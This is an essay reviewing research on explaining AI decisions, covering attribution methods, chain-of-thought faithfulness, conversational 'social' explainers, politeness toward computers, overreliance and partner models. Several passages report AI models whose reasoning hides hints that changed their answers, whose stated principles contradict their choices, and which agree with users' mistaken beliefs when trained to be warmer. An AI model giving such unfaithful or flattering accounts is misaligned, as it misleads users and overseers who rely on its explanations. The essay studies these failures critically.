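Large language models are much harder to explain. Their inputs can run to many thousands of words, and the effect of each word depends on the others. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for a faithful attribution and argues that the common methods each violate one. Gradient methods calculate how the output would respond to tiny changes in the numbers that represent a word, but people want to know the effect of bigger changes, such as removing the word, which can be different. Perturbation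 methods remove or mask words, but the training data may not have included text like this, so the model's response may reveal little about how it handles normal text.

Attribution methods are improving by the usual tests. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces influence directly from the prompt and also through the text the model has already generated. Its method beat the standard approach in all 40 of the main comparisons, by 11 percent on average. However, those tests involve deleting sentences and measuring the effect on the output, so they may be open to the same objection as the perturbation methods.

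A more direct approach is to change something inside the model. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP to features that a sparse autoencoder had extracted from a language model's internal activity. The researchers then switched features off or strengthened them, and checked whether the output changed as the SHAP values implied. Values calculated for a single text were more faithful than averages over many texts. Attributions identified the effects of inserting a word that expressed a sentiment better than chance, but they did no better than chance when the researchers removed such a word. A user who wanted to know the effect of leaving out such a word would therefore have had no good reason to rely on them.

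### A model's account of itself

A language model can also explain its own answers in words. Many models now write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. The model generates these steps as text, and they may omit what determined the answer, even though they read like a description of the computation.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested whether the reasoning of 12 models with publicly available weights acknowledged hints that had changed their answers. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without help and then with a hint that pointed to a wrong option. One hint was that a Stanford professor favoured that option, and another was that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation. Young then checked the reasoning in the 10,276 cases where a model switched to the option in the hint.

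On average it did so in 69.7 percent of these cases, with individual models ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. Models acknowledged the supposed earlier answer only 35.5 percent of the time. Users may see even fewer acknowledgements than these figures suggest, because many read only the final answer. A rougher count based on keywords found some acknowledgement in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the information. They may also simply write short answers that leave out most of their reasoning, but the user is equally uninformed either way.

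The percentages depend heavily on the method. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere reported in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged such hints 39 percent of the time, while Young's figure for the same model is 74.8 percent. Young's hints were more explicit, and the two studies judged acknowledgement differently, so the higher figure is not evidence that the model improved. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), three ways of judging the same 10,276 cases gave 69.7, 74.4 and 82.6 percent.

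Planted hints are also an unusual situation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether explanations help an observer predict what a model will do next. A model would judge, for example, whether a patient had heart disease, and explain its answer. Other language models then predicted its judgement of a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

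gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 75 to 82 percent, the gain is 7 of a possible 25 points, or 28 percent. Gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent across 7,000 pairs of cases and 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. A model's own explanations helped 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points more than explanations of the same answer by models from other families. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some access to their own workings.

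Explanations therefore contain real information, but they can mislead. Between 5 and 15 percent were bad enough that all the predicting models got the next case wrong. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

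Some predictions fail because the model gives varying answers to the same question, which makes it hard to predict however well it explains itself. Mayne and colleagues estimate that this inconsistency limits the possible gain for one model, Qwen3-32B, to about 78 percent. Its measured gain was about 36 percent, so inconsistency is not the main cause of the failures. Most of the observers in such research are also language models, but *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) included human users, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive.

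An average gain doesn't help someone trying to understand one decision tell whether the explanation they received is misleading. Where possible, a language model should therefore not be the source of facts about Architecture. In Xuan and colleagues' chatbot, the language model only interprets the question and picks an explanation method, which ordinary software then runs on the credit model. The numbers come from a calculation, although the language model can still misinterpret the question. General knowledge needs checking too, since *Conversational Explanations* found that language models gave untrue answers about basic machine learning concepts and explanation techniques.

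### Could the explanation stop at Relevance?

Many users, like the resident physician in the hospital review, seem to want explanations that leave out facts about Architecture, which can be hard to follow and sometimes wrong. A designer of a clinical tool told Liao and colleagues that doctors dislike explanations that amount to "this is how I do it, take it or leave it" and want help with everything around the decision instead.

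The loan shows what would go missing. Without Architecture, the bank could say that the score estimates repayment and that paying off debt would help. It could not say how much debt, and the applicant who stopped at the average ratio would fail again by one point. Or suppose that €780 of the monthly repayments on file belongs to a car loan that the applicant has already paid off. The true ratio is then 27 percent, and the bank should have approved the application. The applicant can only find the mistake by learning that the program used a figure of 45. (The law may entitle applicants to some of this information as well.)

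Still, the objection is partly right. In these examples, the applicant needs two or three facts about Architecture and has no use for the rest of the formula. Someone whose loan the bank approved may need none. Few users want to understand the system completely, so it is more useful to start from what the person is trying to do. An applicant planning to reapply needs the pass mark and the effect of paying off debt, while one who suspects an error needs the recorded figures.

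This also reduces the faithfulness problem, because many of the facts that users need don't depend on reading a model's weights. A developer can state which records a system receives, whether it can search the web and which groups of people its tests covered. Operators can establish other facts by experiment. If a bank used a language model to assess loans, it could submit the same application 100 times with a debt ratio of 45 percent and 100 times with 27 percent, then compare the approval rates. The comparison would support a counterfactual without any claim about how the model reasons. The result would apply only to the version tested, so the bank would have to repeat the experiment after every update.

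## The explaining system as a social actor

A bank's explaining system could have every fact about a refused loan and still give the applicant ones that don't answer their question. A loan officer would avoid this by asking what the applicant wanted to know. The Paderborn and Bielefeld researchers think explaining systems should ask too, and they describe such systems as social actors. People use "social actor" to mean several things, and an objection to one meaning often doesn't apply to the others.

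### What the phrase can mean

The most modest claim is that the system takes a role in a conversation. It answers questions, asks some of its own and adjusts the explanation to the replies. *Roles and Relationships*, a chapter in the 2026 book that Rohlfing and colleagues edited, describes explainer and explainee as roles in a dialogue game. Each role has norms, powers and responsibilities, and whoever takes it on must qualify for it. A program can presumably qualify by making suitable moves, as a chess program can play White.

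A claim about social response is that users treat the system as they would treat a person, for example by being tactful about its mistakes. The most ambitious claim is that the system is an agent, with interests of its own or responsibility for what it does.

Some of these claims can be true when others are false. Drivers swear at cars that won't start, even though the cars don't converse with them. Callers answer questions from automated telephone menus, which act on the answers, but few callers worry about offending the menu. Neither case is a reason to think the machine has interests.

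The proposal to track what users know and want to know about Architecture and Relevance requires only the conversational role. Users must be willing to answer questions and admit confusion, but this doesn't require a strong social response to the system, since people also answer questions on paper forms. Such a response could even make users less open, because people who want to look competent may hide what they don't understand. Howley and colleagues found that students asked more questions when they learned with a robot than with a human teacher.

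### Why a conversation?

Much of the case for explaining through conversation comes from Tim Miller's 2019 review of research on explanation in philosophy, psychology and other social sciences. In Miller's account, everyday explanations are contrastive, since a person who asks why something happened usually wants to know why it happened instead of something else. They are selective, because the explainer picks one or two of many causes. They are also conversational, and the explainer fits them to what the listener already believes.

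An explanation of the refused loan should cover why the bank refused it rather than approving it. Choosing which cause to mention is harder, because the best choice depends on whether the applicant wants to reapply soon or suspects a mistake in the bank's records, and the explainer has to find out which.

Keenan and Sokol (2023) observe in *Mind the Gap!* that XAI researchers took up the point about contrast but largely neglected the one about dialogue. These researchers developed many ways of generating counterfactuals, which an algorithm can do without a user present. Keenan and Sokol don't think a clickable chart makes up for the missing dialogue, since it gives users only an illusion of agency. Some systems let users adjust a counterfactual, for instance by asking for one that involves a particular input, and Keenan and Sokol consider this a limited improvement.

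Rohlfing and colleagues call their alternative social explainable AI, or sXAI. They define it as systems that interact with users in a way that lets the explanation adapt to them step by step. The book proposes three dimensions for such systems:

- **Patternedness:** Different settings bring different roles. A loan officer who is checking a refusal can expect a different conversation from the applicant's.
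- **Incrementality:** The explanation grows out of contributions from both partners, who adapt to each other.
- **Multimodality:** The system can use pictures and sound as well as words.

In some respects this is more a research programme than a description of existing software. Buhl, Wrede and colleagues (2026) report in *Adaptation* that early systems mostly treated a user's characteristics as fixed, and that more recent ones show the first signs of adapting during the exchange.

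### Monitoring and scaffolding

In the Paderborn and Bielefeld framework, co-construction depends on monitoring, which means finding out what the explainee currently understands, and scaffolding, which means adjusting the help to fit. According to *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (2025), an explainer can monitor by asking diagnostic and verification questions, and then scaffold by changing the amount of assistance. The term "scaffolding" comes from research on how adults help children with tasks slightly too hard for them, and withdraw the help as the children improve.

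Suppose the applicant with a score of 54 opens a chat on the bank's website and asks why the bank refused the loan. The system gives the score and the pass mark of 60, then asks whether the applicant wants to see how the bank calculated the score or find out what would change the result. This question is monitoring, because the system has no information yet about what the applicant is trying to do.

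The applicant wants to change the result and asks whether lowering the debt ratio to the average would be enough. The applicant has mistaken the average for the pass mark. The system replies that the average ratio of 30 percent would give a score of 59, and that 27 percent would give 60. In this example of scaffolding, the system corrects the one mistake that matters for the applicant's plan and leaves out the weights in the formula.

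To check that the figure is usable, the system adds that 27 percent means repayments of €1,170 a month and asks how that compares with what the applicant pays now. The applicant replies that it is the same, because they finished paying for the car in March. The system then shows the bank's record of €1,950, which still includes €780 for the car, and explains how to send a loan officer proof that the debt is paid off.

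By the end of the conversation, the subject of the explanation had changed from the refusal to an entry in the bank's records. Neither the applicant nor the system could have identified that entry at the start. The applicant also supplied a fact that the system lacked. The researchers hold that scaffolding can go in this direction too, from the applicant to the system.

Their framework puts the process in symbols. Let C(t) be what the explainee understands at time t. The explainer cannot observe C(t) and has to estimate it from what the explainee says and does. Let M(t) be that estimate, and let G(t) be the explainer's goal, which is what the explainee should come to understand. Monitoring updates M, and scaffolding is meant to reduce the difference between M and G. The goal can also change over time, as it did here from how to reach 60 to how to correct the record. The framework does not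 specify how to measure the difference or which signals the estimate should use.

It also places the conversation in a wider social practice. People learn a routine for explaining, in which they establish that a topic matters, settle what needs explaining, explain it, close the topic and move on. They bring expectations from this routine to machines. An applicant who expects to ask questions may take a one-way explanation to mean that the bank doesn't want any.

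The evidence that monitoring a listener's understanding matters comes mainly from conversations between people. In an experiment that Clark and Krych published in 2004, pairs who could not monitor each other at all made eight times as many errors on a joint task as pairs who could. This supports giving an explaining system some way to check what its user has understood, but it doesn't show that current software can do this well.

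### Explaining without opening the box

The sociologist Elena Esposito defends explanation as conversation on more radical grounds. In *Does Explainability Require Transparency?* (2023), she argues that explainability and transparency are separate, whereas many researchers assume that an opaque model must become more transparent, with some loss of accuracy, before anyone can explain it. People can follow the workings of a transparent system, while an explainable system gives understandable accounts of its results, which it can produce afterwards without any change to the model.

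Esposito draws on the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who argued that listeners have no access to a speaker's mind and construct their own understanding from what they hear, rather than receiving the speaker's thoughts. When a colleague explains a decision, they reformulate it to suit the question, and nobody expects to inspect their brain. The explanation succeeds if the listener understands enough to respond, object or elaborate. In Esposito's view, people who demand more than this from an algorithm apply a double standard.

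This is a convincing argument against demanding complete transparency, but it is too weak as a test of a good explanation. If the bank's system told the applicant that a low income had caused the refusal, the applicant could respond, object and elaborate, and might then waste a year trying to earn more. The principle GPT-5.2 gave for its choice in the car dilemma would also have passed this test, although the model didn't follow it consistently.

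Esposito accepts that the information in an explanation will usually differ from what the machine used. That seems harmless when the explanation simplifies, but not when it leads the user to try to change the wrong thing. There is also some justification for holding machines' explanations to a stricter standard than people's. A bank can require a loan officer to apply a stated reason in the next similar case, and people have long experience of how other people's reasons go wrong.

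Keenan and Sokol apply Luhmann's theory more strictly. For Luhmann, society consists of communication, and only communication communicates. Computers and screens help make communication possible but don't take part in it, and the same is true of individual people. On this theory, neither an explaining system nor the applicant is a social actor in any deep sense. Keenan and Sokol still recommend interactive explainers that respond to users over several exchanges, so one can argue for the conversational role while denying that the machine communicates.

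Relevance also matters in Keenan and Sokol's account. Luhmann divides modern society into systems such as law, science and the economy, each with its own way of making sense of an event. A lawyer might ask whether the bank was allowed to use a given input, while a manager asks whether the refusals save money. Both questions concern the same formula, but an explainer who prepared for one could easily fail to answer the other. Keenan and Sokol are more cautious than Esposito about correctness. They warn that explanations from a separate model are often not guaranteed to be correct, and note that researchers prefer models that people can interpret directly for high-stakes uses.

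### Are people polite to computers?

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and others at Stanford University argued from experiments that people automatically apply social rules to computers, even while they deny that computers deserve it. Researchers call this the "computers are social actors" paradigm. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) summarises experiments in which people answered polite computers politely, applied gender stereotypes to computers with gender cues, and favoured computers they had been teamed with. In *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, Fogg and Nass (1997) found that people gave more help to a computer that had helped them earlier than to a different one. They also worked longer and did better work for the computer that had helped them.

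Reeves and Nass argued that people respond socially to computers because human brains evolved when only living things behaved socially. On their account, people react to a machine's social cues before thinking about where the cues come from. If they are right, growing familiarity with computers should not change this reaction.

People tend to be kinder about someone's performance when that person asks them directly. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated a 1994 experiment to test whether people extend this courtesy to computers. A computer presented each participant with 20 facts about American culture, such as how many teenagers kiss on a first date, and then set a test of 12 questions. It told all participants that they had got the same eight right and praised its own teaching. Participants then rated the session on 21 adjectives, either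 on the same computer or on an identical one in the next room.

| Study | Participants compared | Rated on the same computer | Rated on another computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (1994) | 20 | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Heyselaar's replication | 132 | 5.7 | 5.7 |

The original difference was very large, about one and a half standard deviations, but there were only ten people in each group. The replication could have missed a small difference, but not one nearly that large. Heyselaar concludes that the effect occurs when a technology is new and fades as people get used to it.

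The scores could also mean that participants were polite to both computers. If people had simply stopped being polite, the rating on the same computer should have fallen towards 4.5. Instead it stayed where it was, and the rating on the other computer rose to about the same level. Heyselaar mentions that participants today may assume that all computers are connected, which might have led them to be polite to both. This is only a possibility, because comparing raw scores across thirty years and two countries is risky, but the replication doesn't rule it out.

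The novelty explanation also has problems. Heyselaar supports it with earlier studies that found no social effect, including one of a text-based chatbot in 2003 and one of robots in 2021, but most people in those years had surely spent less time with chatbots or robots than with desktop computers. The replication also included no newer device for comparison, so it cannot show that novelty makes the difference.

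### Current chatbots

A chatbot that writes fluent sentences gives people far more to respond to than a machine that called itself "this computer". *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* notes Heyselaar's result but still expects people to respond socially to language models, because the models are new and send stronger social cues. *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits* supports this in part, since in its experiments people came to feel affiliated with language models that imitated human psychological traits, even in short written conversations.

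People can judge a conversational partner favourably even when they know it is artificial. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), respondents who knew that an AI was interviewing them rated it above the midpoint of the scale for being polite, motivating, clear, impartial and compassionate, though compassion scored lowest. These ratings describe how the interviewer behaved. They don't show that respondents felt any obligation towards it, since a person can call a recorded announcement polite without feeling obliged to it.

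*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classified the tone of users in 250,000 conversations with AI. It found that 81.5 percent were blunt, meaning they made bare requests with no softening, 11.6 percent were neutral and 5.6 percent were polite. The remaining 1.3 percent were rude or deferential. This suggests that most users don't approach a chatbot as they would a stranger whose help they needed. It doesn't directly contradict the Stanford experiments, because a person who types bare commands may still hesitate to criticise the system when talking to it.

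People also treat language models differently from humans when money is at stake. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) ran a preregistered online experiment, reported in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, in which 3,552 participants played two-player economic games. Fairness, trust and cooperation fell when language models were involved, although an automatic response to social cues should have kept them from falling.

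These studies measure different things, so their findings can all be true. A user may feel some rapport with a chatbot, give it orders and refuse to share money with it. *The User-In-Context Framework* adds that the original experiments mostly involved single sessions with computers that followed fixed rules, whereas a current chatbot may remember its user for months. The uncertainty matters little for the design proposal, because a system that asks good questions can work for a blunt user as well as for a friendly one.

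### Trust without accuracy

A more serious worry is that social cues may lead people to trust a system too much. Alpsancar and Klenk (2026) argue in *The Risk of Manipulation and Deception in sXAI* that interaction and human-like presentation can make a system appear trustworthy regardless of how adequate its explanations are. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) reports that people judge polite systems more trustworthy, although the politeness may only reproduce patterns in the training data.

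An explanation may have this effect even without content. In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues tested a program that recommended food. Some participants received real explanations and others "placebic" ones, which had the form of a reason but conveyed no information. In this small study, the empty explanations produced similar levels of trust to the real ones. In *Rethinking Explainable AI* (2025), Masters, Gallagher and colleagues argue that XAI's borrowing from the social sciences makes deceptive explanations more likely, and they demonstrate the problem in a user study.

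Trust does harm when it leads to overreliance, which means accepting a system's advice when the advice is wrong. In a 2025 study with 306 participants, Gaole He and colleagues compared a chat interface for AI explanations with a dashboard. The chat interface gave people a better understanding of the AI system and made them trust it more. People overrelied on the AI with both interfaces, and more so when a language model conducted the conversation. This is probably the most important result for the proposal, because it suggests that conversation can improve understanding and still leave people too ready to accept bad advice.

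Explanations can have this effect in any format. In another 2025 experiment, Sunnie Kim and colleagues gave 308 people answers from a language model and found that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the system gave sources or when the explanation contained inconsistencies. The results for laypeople in the skin disease experiment described earlier fit this pattern.

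An average score can hide such harm. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and users accept 70 percent of its right answers and 40 percent of its wrong ones. They accept 56 right answers and reject 12 wrong ones, so they are right in 68 cases. If a friendlier interface raises the acceptance rates to 90 and 80 percent, users are right in 72 + 4 = 76 cases, but they follow 16 wrong answers instead of 8. If the wrong answers are the dangerous ones, as they might be in a hospital, the friendlier interface could be worse.

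A social manner may also make the system less accurate. Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues trained five language models to respond more warmly and reported in 2025 that the models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. The warmer models were also more likely to agree with users' mistaken beliefs, especially when the users said they were sad. This fault is particularly bad in an explainer, because scaffolding often starts with telling someone that they have misunderstood.

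Telling users that they are talking to an AI is a limited remedy. According to *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust*, disclosure leaves the human-like cues in place and may only change how people interpret them. Alpsancar and Klenk see more promise in users with a "healthy distrust", who can question an adaptive system until it gives them an explanation that suits their needs. They concede that this takes considerable skill, which is hard to reconcile with the promise that AI saves effort.

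### Who answers for the decision?

If the bank's system had assured the applicant that 27 percent would be enough and the bank then refused again, the applicant might well blame the system. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) warns that people could come to see systems that explain decisions afterwards as blameworthy agents, which would obscure their developers' responsibility. People are probably more likely to see a system this way if it apologises in the first person.

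Rohlfing, Alpsancar and Schulte (2026), in *Responsibilities in sXAI*, come closest to claiming agency for explaining systems. They expect users to increasingly regard adaptive systems as partners and respond to them with something like the resentment or gratitude that people feel towards each other. They argue that a role in a conversation carries responsibilities, so people can expect such a system to act responsibly. But because its grasp of norms is limited, they call it a "marginal agent", whose partners can support it in the capacities it lacks.

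The philosopher David Shoemaker separates three kinds of responsibility. Roughly, an act is attributable to an agent if it expresses the agent's character, an agent is answerable if others can ask it to justify its judgement, and an agent is accountable if others can fairly blame it for how it treated them. An explaining system seems closest to being answerable, because it gives reasons on request. But answering for a decision also involves standing by the reasons or giving them up, and the bank's system can do neither. It can only pass on the reasons for a policy that the bank can change.

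The idea of a marginal agent fits young children better than it fits AI systems. Adults treat a child as slightly more responsible than it is, partly because this helps the child become more responsible. Resentment towards a loan program doesn't change the program unless a developer reads the complaint and alters the software. Expecting a system to "act responsibly" therefore seems to mean expecting the people who build and run it to do so. Users may still resent the system, as they do cars, and designers have to allow for that.

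Others keep responsibility with people and give explanations a different role. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, assumes that only humans can be responsible agents, and argues that explanations are needed because of what these agents owe to the people their decisions affect. *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* proposes keeping a human in the loop and giving that person the reasons behind a recommendation, so that they can properly take responsibility for acting on it. Both views allow for a system that converses, as long as it can refer the applicant to someone at the bank with the authority to reconsider.

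### Tools or partners?

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has argued for decades that designers should build powerful tools that leave people in control, and stop modelling software on teammates. He proposes letting people explore a decision for themselves instead of having it explained to them afterwards. In a loan application, for example, they could move sliders for income or debt and watch the result change.

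Sliders would help the loan applicant in some ways. By moving the debt ratio from 45 to 27 percent, the applicant could see where the refusal becomes an approval, without a friendly voice inspiring undue trust. A screen showing the recorded debts would also have revealed the finished car loan sooner than the conversation did. However, an income slider that left the debt ratio fixed would overstate the raise needed by €4,000, and the applicant might not notice the error.

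Exploration works best when users already know what to vary. It suits questions about Architecture, since a program can recalculate a score as often as users like. Many questions about Relevance cannot be answered by changing inputs. A patient who asks whether a 30 percent risk is a reason to postpone an operation needs an answer that accounts for the operation and for what the patient already understands about risk.

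A system can also converse without pretending to be human, which makes the choice between a tool and a partner less stark. It can ask what the user wants to do, check the reply and correct a mistake without having a name, face or feelings. Xuan and colleagues' chatbot already does some of this when it points out that an explanation doesn't support the user's conclusion. Some of the exchange could also take place through buttons. For example, the loan system's opening question had two possible answers, and the applicant could have clicked on one.

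Plain presentation may not remove the social response entirely. The computer in the 1994 experiment had no face or voice and avoided the word "I", and participants apparently still treated it politely. Human-like wording isn't always harmful, either. In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues gave 404 people medical questions along with answers from an AI search engine. When the AI's answers began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with them less often and answered the questions more accurately. An impersonal version, "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant, though this alone doesn't show that the first-person wording worked better. A designer could reasonably keep wording that makes users check an answer and drop wording that only makes the system more likeable.

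## What the system needs to know about its user

A person explaining something forms beliefs about what the listener knows, wants and can follow, and revises them during the conversation. Psychologists call these beliefs a partner model. The loan system had a rudimentary one once the applicant said they wanted to change the result.

A partner model can cover almost anything about a person, including their mood. Schaffer and colleagues focus on the explainee's interests and technical model (what the explainee knows or believes about the artifact). Splitting each of these into Architecture and Relevance gives the four entries already shown for a patient.

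A technical model develops in stages. People first identify the parts of a thing, then learn how the parts are related and how to work with them. A technical model can also contain mistakes. Suppose a hospital doctor is new to the kidney program and sees an estimate of 30 percent, mostly because of the patient's creatinine. Suppose also that the program receives no information about medicines. An accurate record of the doctor might look like this:

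| | Architecture | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Knows which four inputs raised or lowered the estimate, but not that the program ignores medicines | Knows that the program warns of kidney injury, but wrongly believes that it also shows what to treat |
| Interest | None so far | Strong: wants to know how to lower this patient's risk |

An explaining system would have to infer all this from what the doctor types or clicks. Human explainers have a similar problem, and the Paderborn researchers asked them how they deal with it.

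### What nine explainers believed

Schaffer and colleagues interviewed nine students who each explained the board game Quarto! to a stranger, with the game out of sight. Before the meeting, each student said what the stranger, or explainee, probably knew and enjoyed about board games. After the explanation, the students answered similar questions, watched scenes from the recording and described what the explainee had known and needed at each point. *Retrospective Video Recall for Analyzing Cognitive Processes in Naturalistic Explanations* compares this method with thinking aloud, which would require explainers to report their thoughts as they had them, something they could hardly do in front of the explainee.

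The coders found 991 segments about the explainee's knowledge or interests that they could assign to Architecture or Relevance. Two coders reached a kappa of .75 on three of the nine sets of interviews. The table shows the number of segments in each category.

| Interview | Knowledge: Architecture / Relevance | Interests: Architecture / Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Before the explanation | 46 / 35 | 58 / 107 |
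| Scenes from the start | 53 / 13 | 25 / 2 |
| Scenes from the middle | 89 / 32 | 66 / 23 |
| Scenes from the end | 31 / 14 | 27 / 2 |
| After the explanation | 134 / 86 | 83 / 65 |

Before explaining the game, explainers talked about Relevance interests almost twice as much as Architecture interests. Eight of the nine expected the other person to care about winning, and five mentioned a chance to socialise. But they began their explanations by describing the pieces and the board. Schaffer and colleagues suspect that explainers assumed everybody knows what games are for.

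The interviewers changed their question partway through the study, which may partly explain why interest in Relevance seems to collapse in the table as soon as the explanation began. Before the meeting, they asked what the person would enjoy about board games. When they showed the scenes, they asked about "knowledge needs", because questions about interests had produced short answers in pilot studies. People will naturally mention winning when asked what a stranger enjoys, and the pieces when asked what a listener needed to know in the first minute. Schaffer and colleagues accept that some of the answers they coded as interests weren't interests in the narrow sense.

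They also report that explainers struggled to anticipate interests in Relevance, such as an interest in the meaning behind a rule, and often learned of them only when the explainee spoke up. The counts support this only modestly. Across all the scenes, explainers inferred 6 of 27 interests in Relevance (22 percent) and 33 of 118 in Architecture (28 percent), and learned of the rest from the explainee. The difference is clearest at the start, where explainers inferred 15 interests in Architecture and only one in Relevance.

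Several student explainers said they had been too busy explaining to pay attention to the other person's needs. Software doesn't have this difficulty, which is probably the best reason to think an explaining system could do better than the students did.

By the end, explainers thought their partners understood most of the game but lacked a clear picture of it and didn't quite know how to act in particular situations. Some had stopped explaining anyway, because they felt that not every detail mattered equally and that some things are easier to learn by playing. But many noticed the gaps only while watching the video, so they had not knowingly left them. The interviewer's questions included "What aspects of Quarto does the EE [explainee] not know yet?", which strongly encourages people to look for a gap.

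### Whether explainers get it right

The interviews can't show whether the explainers' beliefs were correct, because the researchers interviewed only the explainers. *Do Explainers Perceive the Explainees' Specific Interests and Knowledge?* reports an experiment with 65 participants that partly solves this problem. The explainees were confederates who openly showed interest in either Architecture or Relevance, so the researchers knew which interest the explainers should perceive. Explainers rated the confederate's interests and knowledge at six points using video recall. Their ratings of interest differed significantly between the two conditions, and the researchers conclude that explainers can perceive which of the two an explainee is interested in.

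The design closely matches that of Terfloth and colleagues' 72-participant experiment. The samples may overlap, so it is safer not to count the second result as a replication of the first. In the larger experiment, explainers seemed to assume an interest in Architecture by default, and a system that copied them would treat the doctor as interested in the program's inputs.

In the experiment with 65 participants, explainers' ratings of the confederates' knowledge also differed between conditions, although the confederates varied their interest rather than their knowledge. The explanations may have differed enough to teach the confederates different things. Explainers may also have inferred knowledge from interest, for instance assuming that someone who asks about strategy has understood the rules. This inference would be a mistake in the doctor's case, where a keen interest in lowering the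 risk accompanies a false belief about how the program can help.

Both experiments made the task fairly easy because the confederates had instructions to show a particular interest. A real user may ask a vague question or none at all. Buhl, Fisher and Rohlfing (2024), in *Changes in Partner Models*, report first evidence that explainers' partner models change in response to what the explainee says. This suggests that a silent user gives an explainer little information for updating its partner model.

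Other researchers at the same centre include much more in the partner model. In *Partner models of explainers*, Gladow and Buhl (2026) also studied it through interviews, as part of a project on adaptive explanation. *Scales manual WP 2.2* (Buhl, Herrmann and Bolinger, 2025) documents the same project's questionnaire, which 84 students filled in about the person they were explaining Quarto! to. It covers the partner's knowledge and interest, but also whether the partner is in a good mood, cooperates, seems insecure or plays to be better than others. It separates knowledge of games in general from knowledge of Quarto!, but doesn't distinguish between Architecture and Relevance.

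General knowledge could usefully be added to the four entries. In Schaffer and colleagues' study, explainers recalled that comparing Quarto! with familiar games had helped their partners understand it. Likewise, a doctor who has used another risk score might only need to hear how the kidney program differs. It is less obvious that an explaining system needs to record insecurity or competitiveness.

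### Five rules

Schaffer and colleagues suggest how a system could use the record to decide what to do. They put this forward as a set of possible indicators, which one can write as rules:

| Decision | Condition |
|---|---|
| Start | Interest is high and knowledge is low |
| Continue | Knowledge is below the required level, or the user has expressed an interest in the topic |
| Switch sides or topics | The user's interest has changed |
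| Explain again | Interest is unchanged and knowledge has not increased |
| Stop | Knowledge is sufficient and the user expresses no further interest |

In the interviews, explainers began with Architecture even though they expected the explainee to be interested in Relevance. This could still fit the start rule if they assumed that the explainee already knew what games are for. Knowledge of Relevance would then be high and knowledge of Architecture low, so the rule would favour Architecture, provided that the explainee had some interest in it. For an AI tool whose purpose is unfamiliar, the same rule would favour starting with Relevance.

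Suppose the system has correctly filled in the doctor's four entries. The doctor has high interest in Relevance and faulty knowledge of it, so the system starts there. It explains that the estimate is a warning to consider when planning the operation and doesn't predict the effect of any treatment.

The doctor then asks whether the program accounted for a painkiller the patient started yesterday. This question is about Architecture, so the system switches to that topic and answers that the program receives no information about medicines. It adds that the real risk may be higher than 30 percent if the painkiller can harm the kidneys.

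The doctor says, "Then I'll bring the creatinine down first, and the risk will drop." The doctor's original interest has returned, but the mistaken belief remains, so the system tries another explanation. It says that creatinine is a marker of how well the kidneys are working, and that a lower reading does not in itself protect them. The doctor types "fine, thanks" and goes to see another patient.

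The rules cause problems at several points in this exchange. When the doctor asked about the painkiller, the switch rule applied, but so did the continue rule, because the doctor still misunderstood what the program was for. The rules give neither priority. Answering the question was surely right, but the system also needed to remember the unfinished topic.

The ending is harder. As written, the stop rule is the exact opposite of the continue rule:

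not (knowledge too low or interest expressed) = knowledge sufficient and no interest expressed

Exactly one of the two conditions therefore always applies, so a user who has lost interest can't end the conversation while a gap remains. The doctor's "fine, thanks" doesn't show that the doctor has understood, so under these conditions the system should keep explaining even after the doctor has left. The human explainers handled this better. Schaffer and colleagues also say that a system may have reasons to stop despite a gap, depending on what the user is going to do, but they don't turn this into a condition.

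The rule about explaining again has no limit either, so a user who remains confused would hear one version after another. Read literally, the rule also applies to a user whose interest has stayed at zero.

The start rule has the opposite fault, because it depends on the user's interest. The doctor learned about the missing medicines only because the painkiller came to mind. People rarely ask about an omission they have no reason to suspect, so a system that waited for interest would not have disclosed this one.

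A designer could deal with most of these problems by separating what the user must know from what the user may want to know. The system would briefly state the essential facts even if nobody asked, then answer questions, and fill other gaps only if the user wanted. It would re-explain a point only once, in a different form, and then suggest asking a colleague. If the user wanted to stop, the system would end the conversation, perhaps with one sentence about an essential point that was still open. Like the five rules, this order is an untested proposal. *Generation and evaluation of adaptive explanations based on dynamic partner-modeling* (2026) takes a more formal approach, in which the best strategy changes as beliefs about the explainee change.

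### How much rests on nine students?

Nine students explaining a board game are a thin basis for rules that might govern a hospital system. Schaffer and colleagues stopped recruiting once they had a clear picture of how the partner models developed. This is common in qualitative research and a reasonable way to find out what explainers think about, but it can't establish how often explainers are right or when they should stop. Six of the nine also had side jobs that involved explaining, so they may have been better at it than most people. The nine may not be a new sample either, since the range and average of the rounds of Quarto! they had played match those of the explainers in the group's 2023 study.

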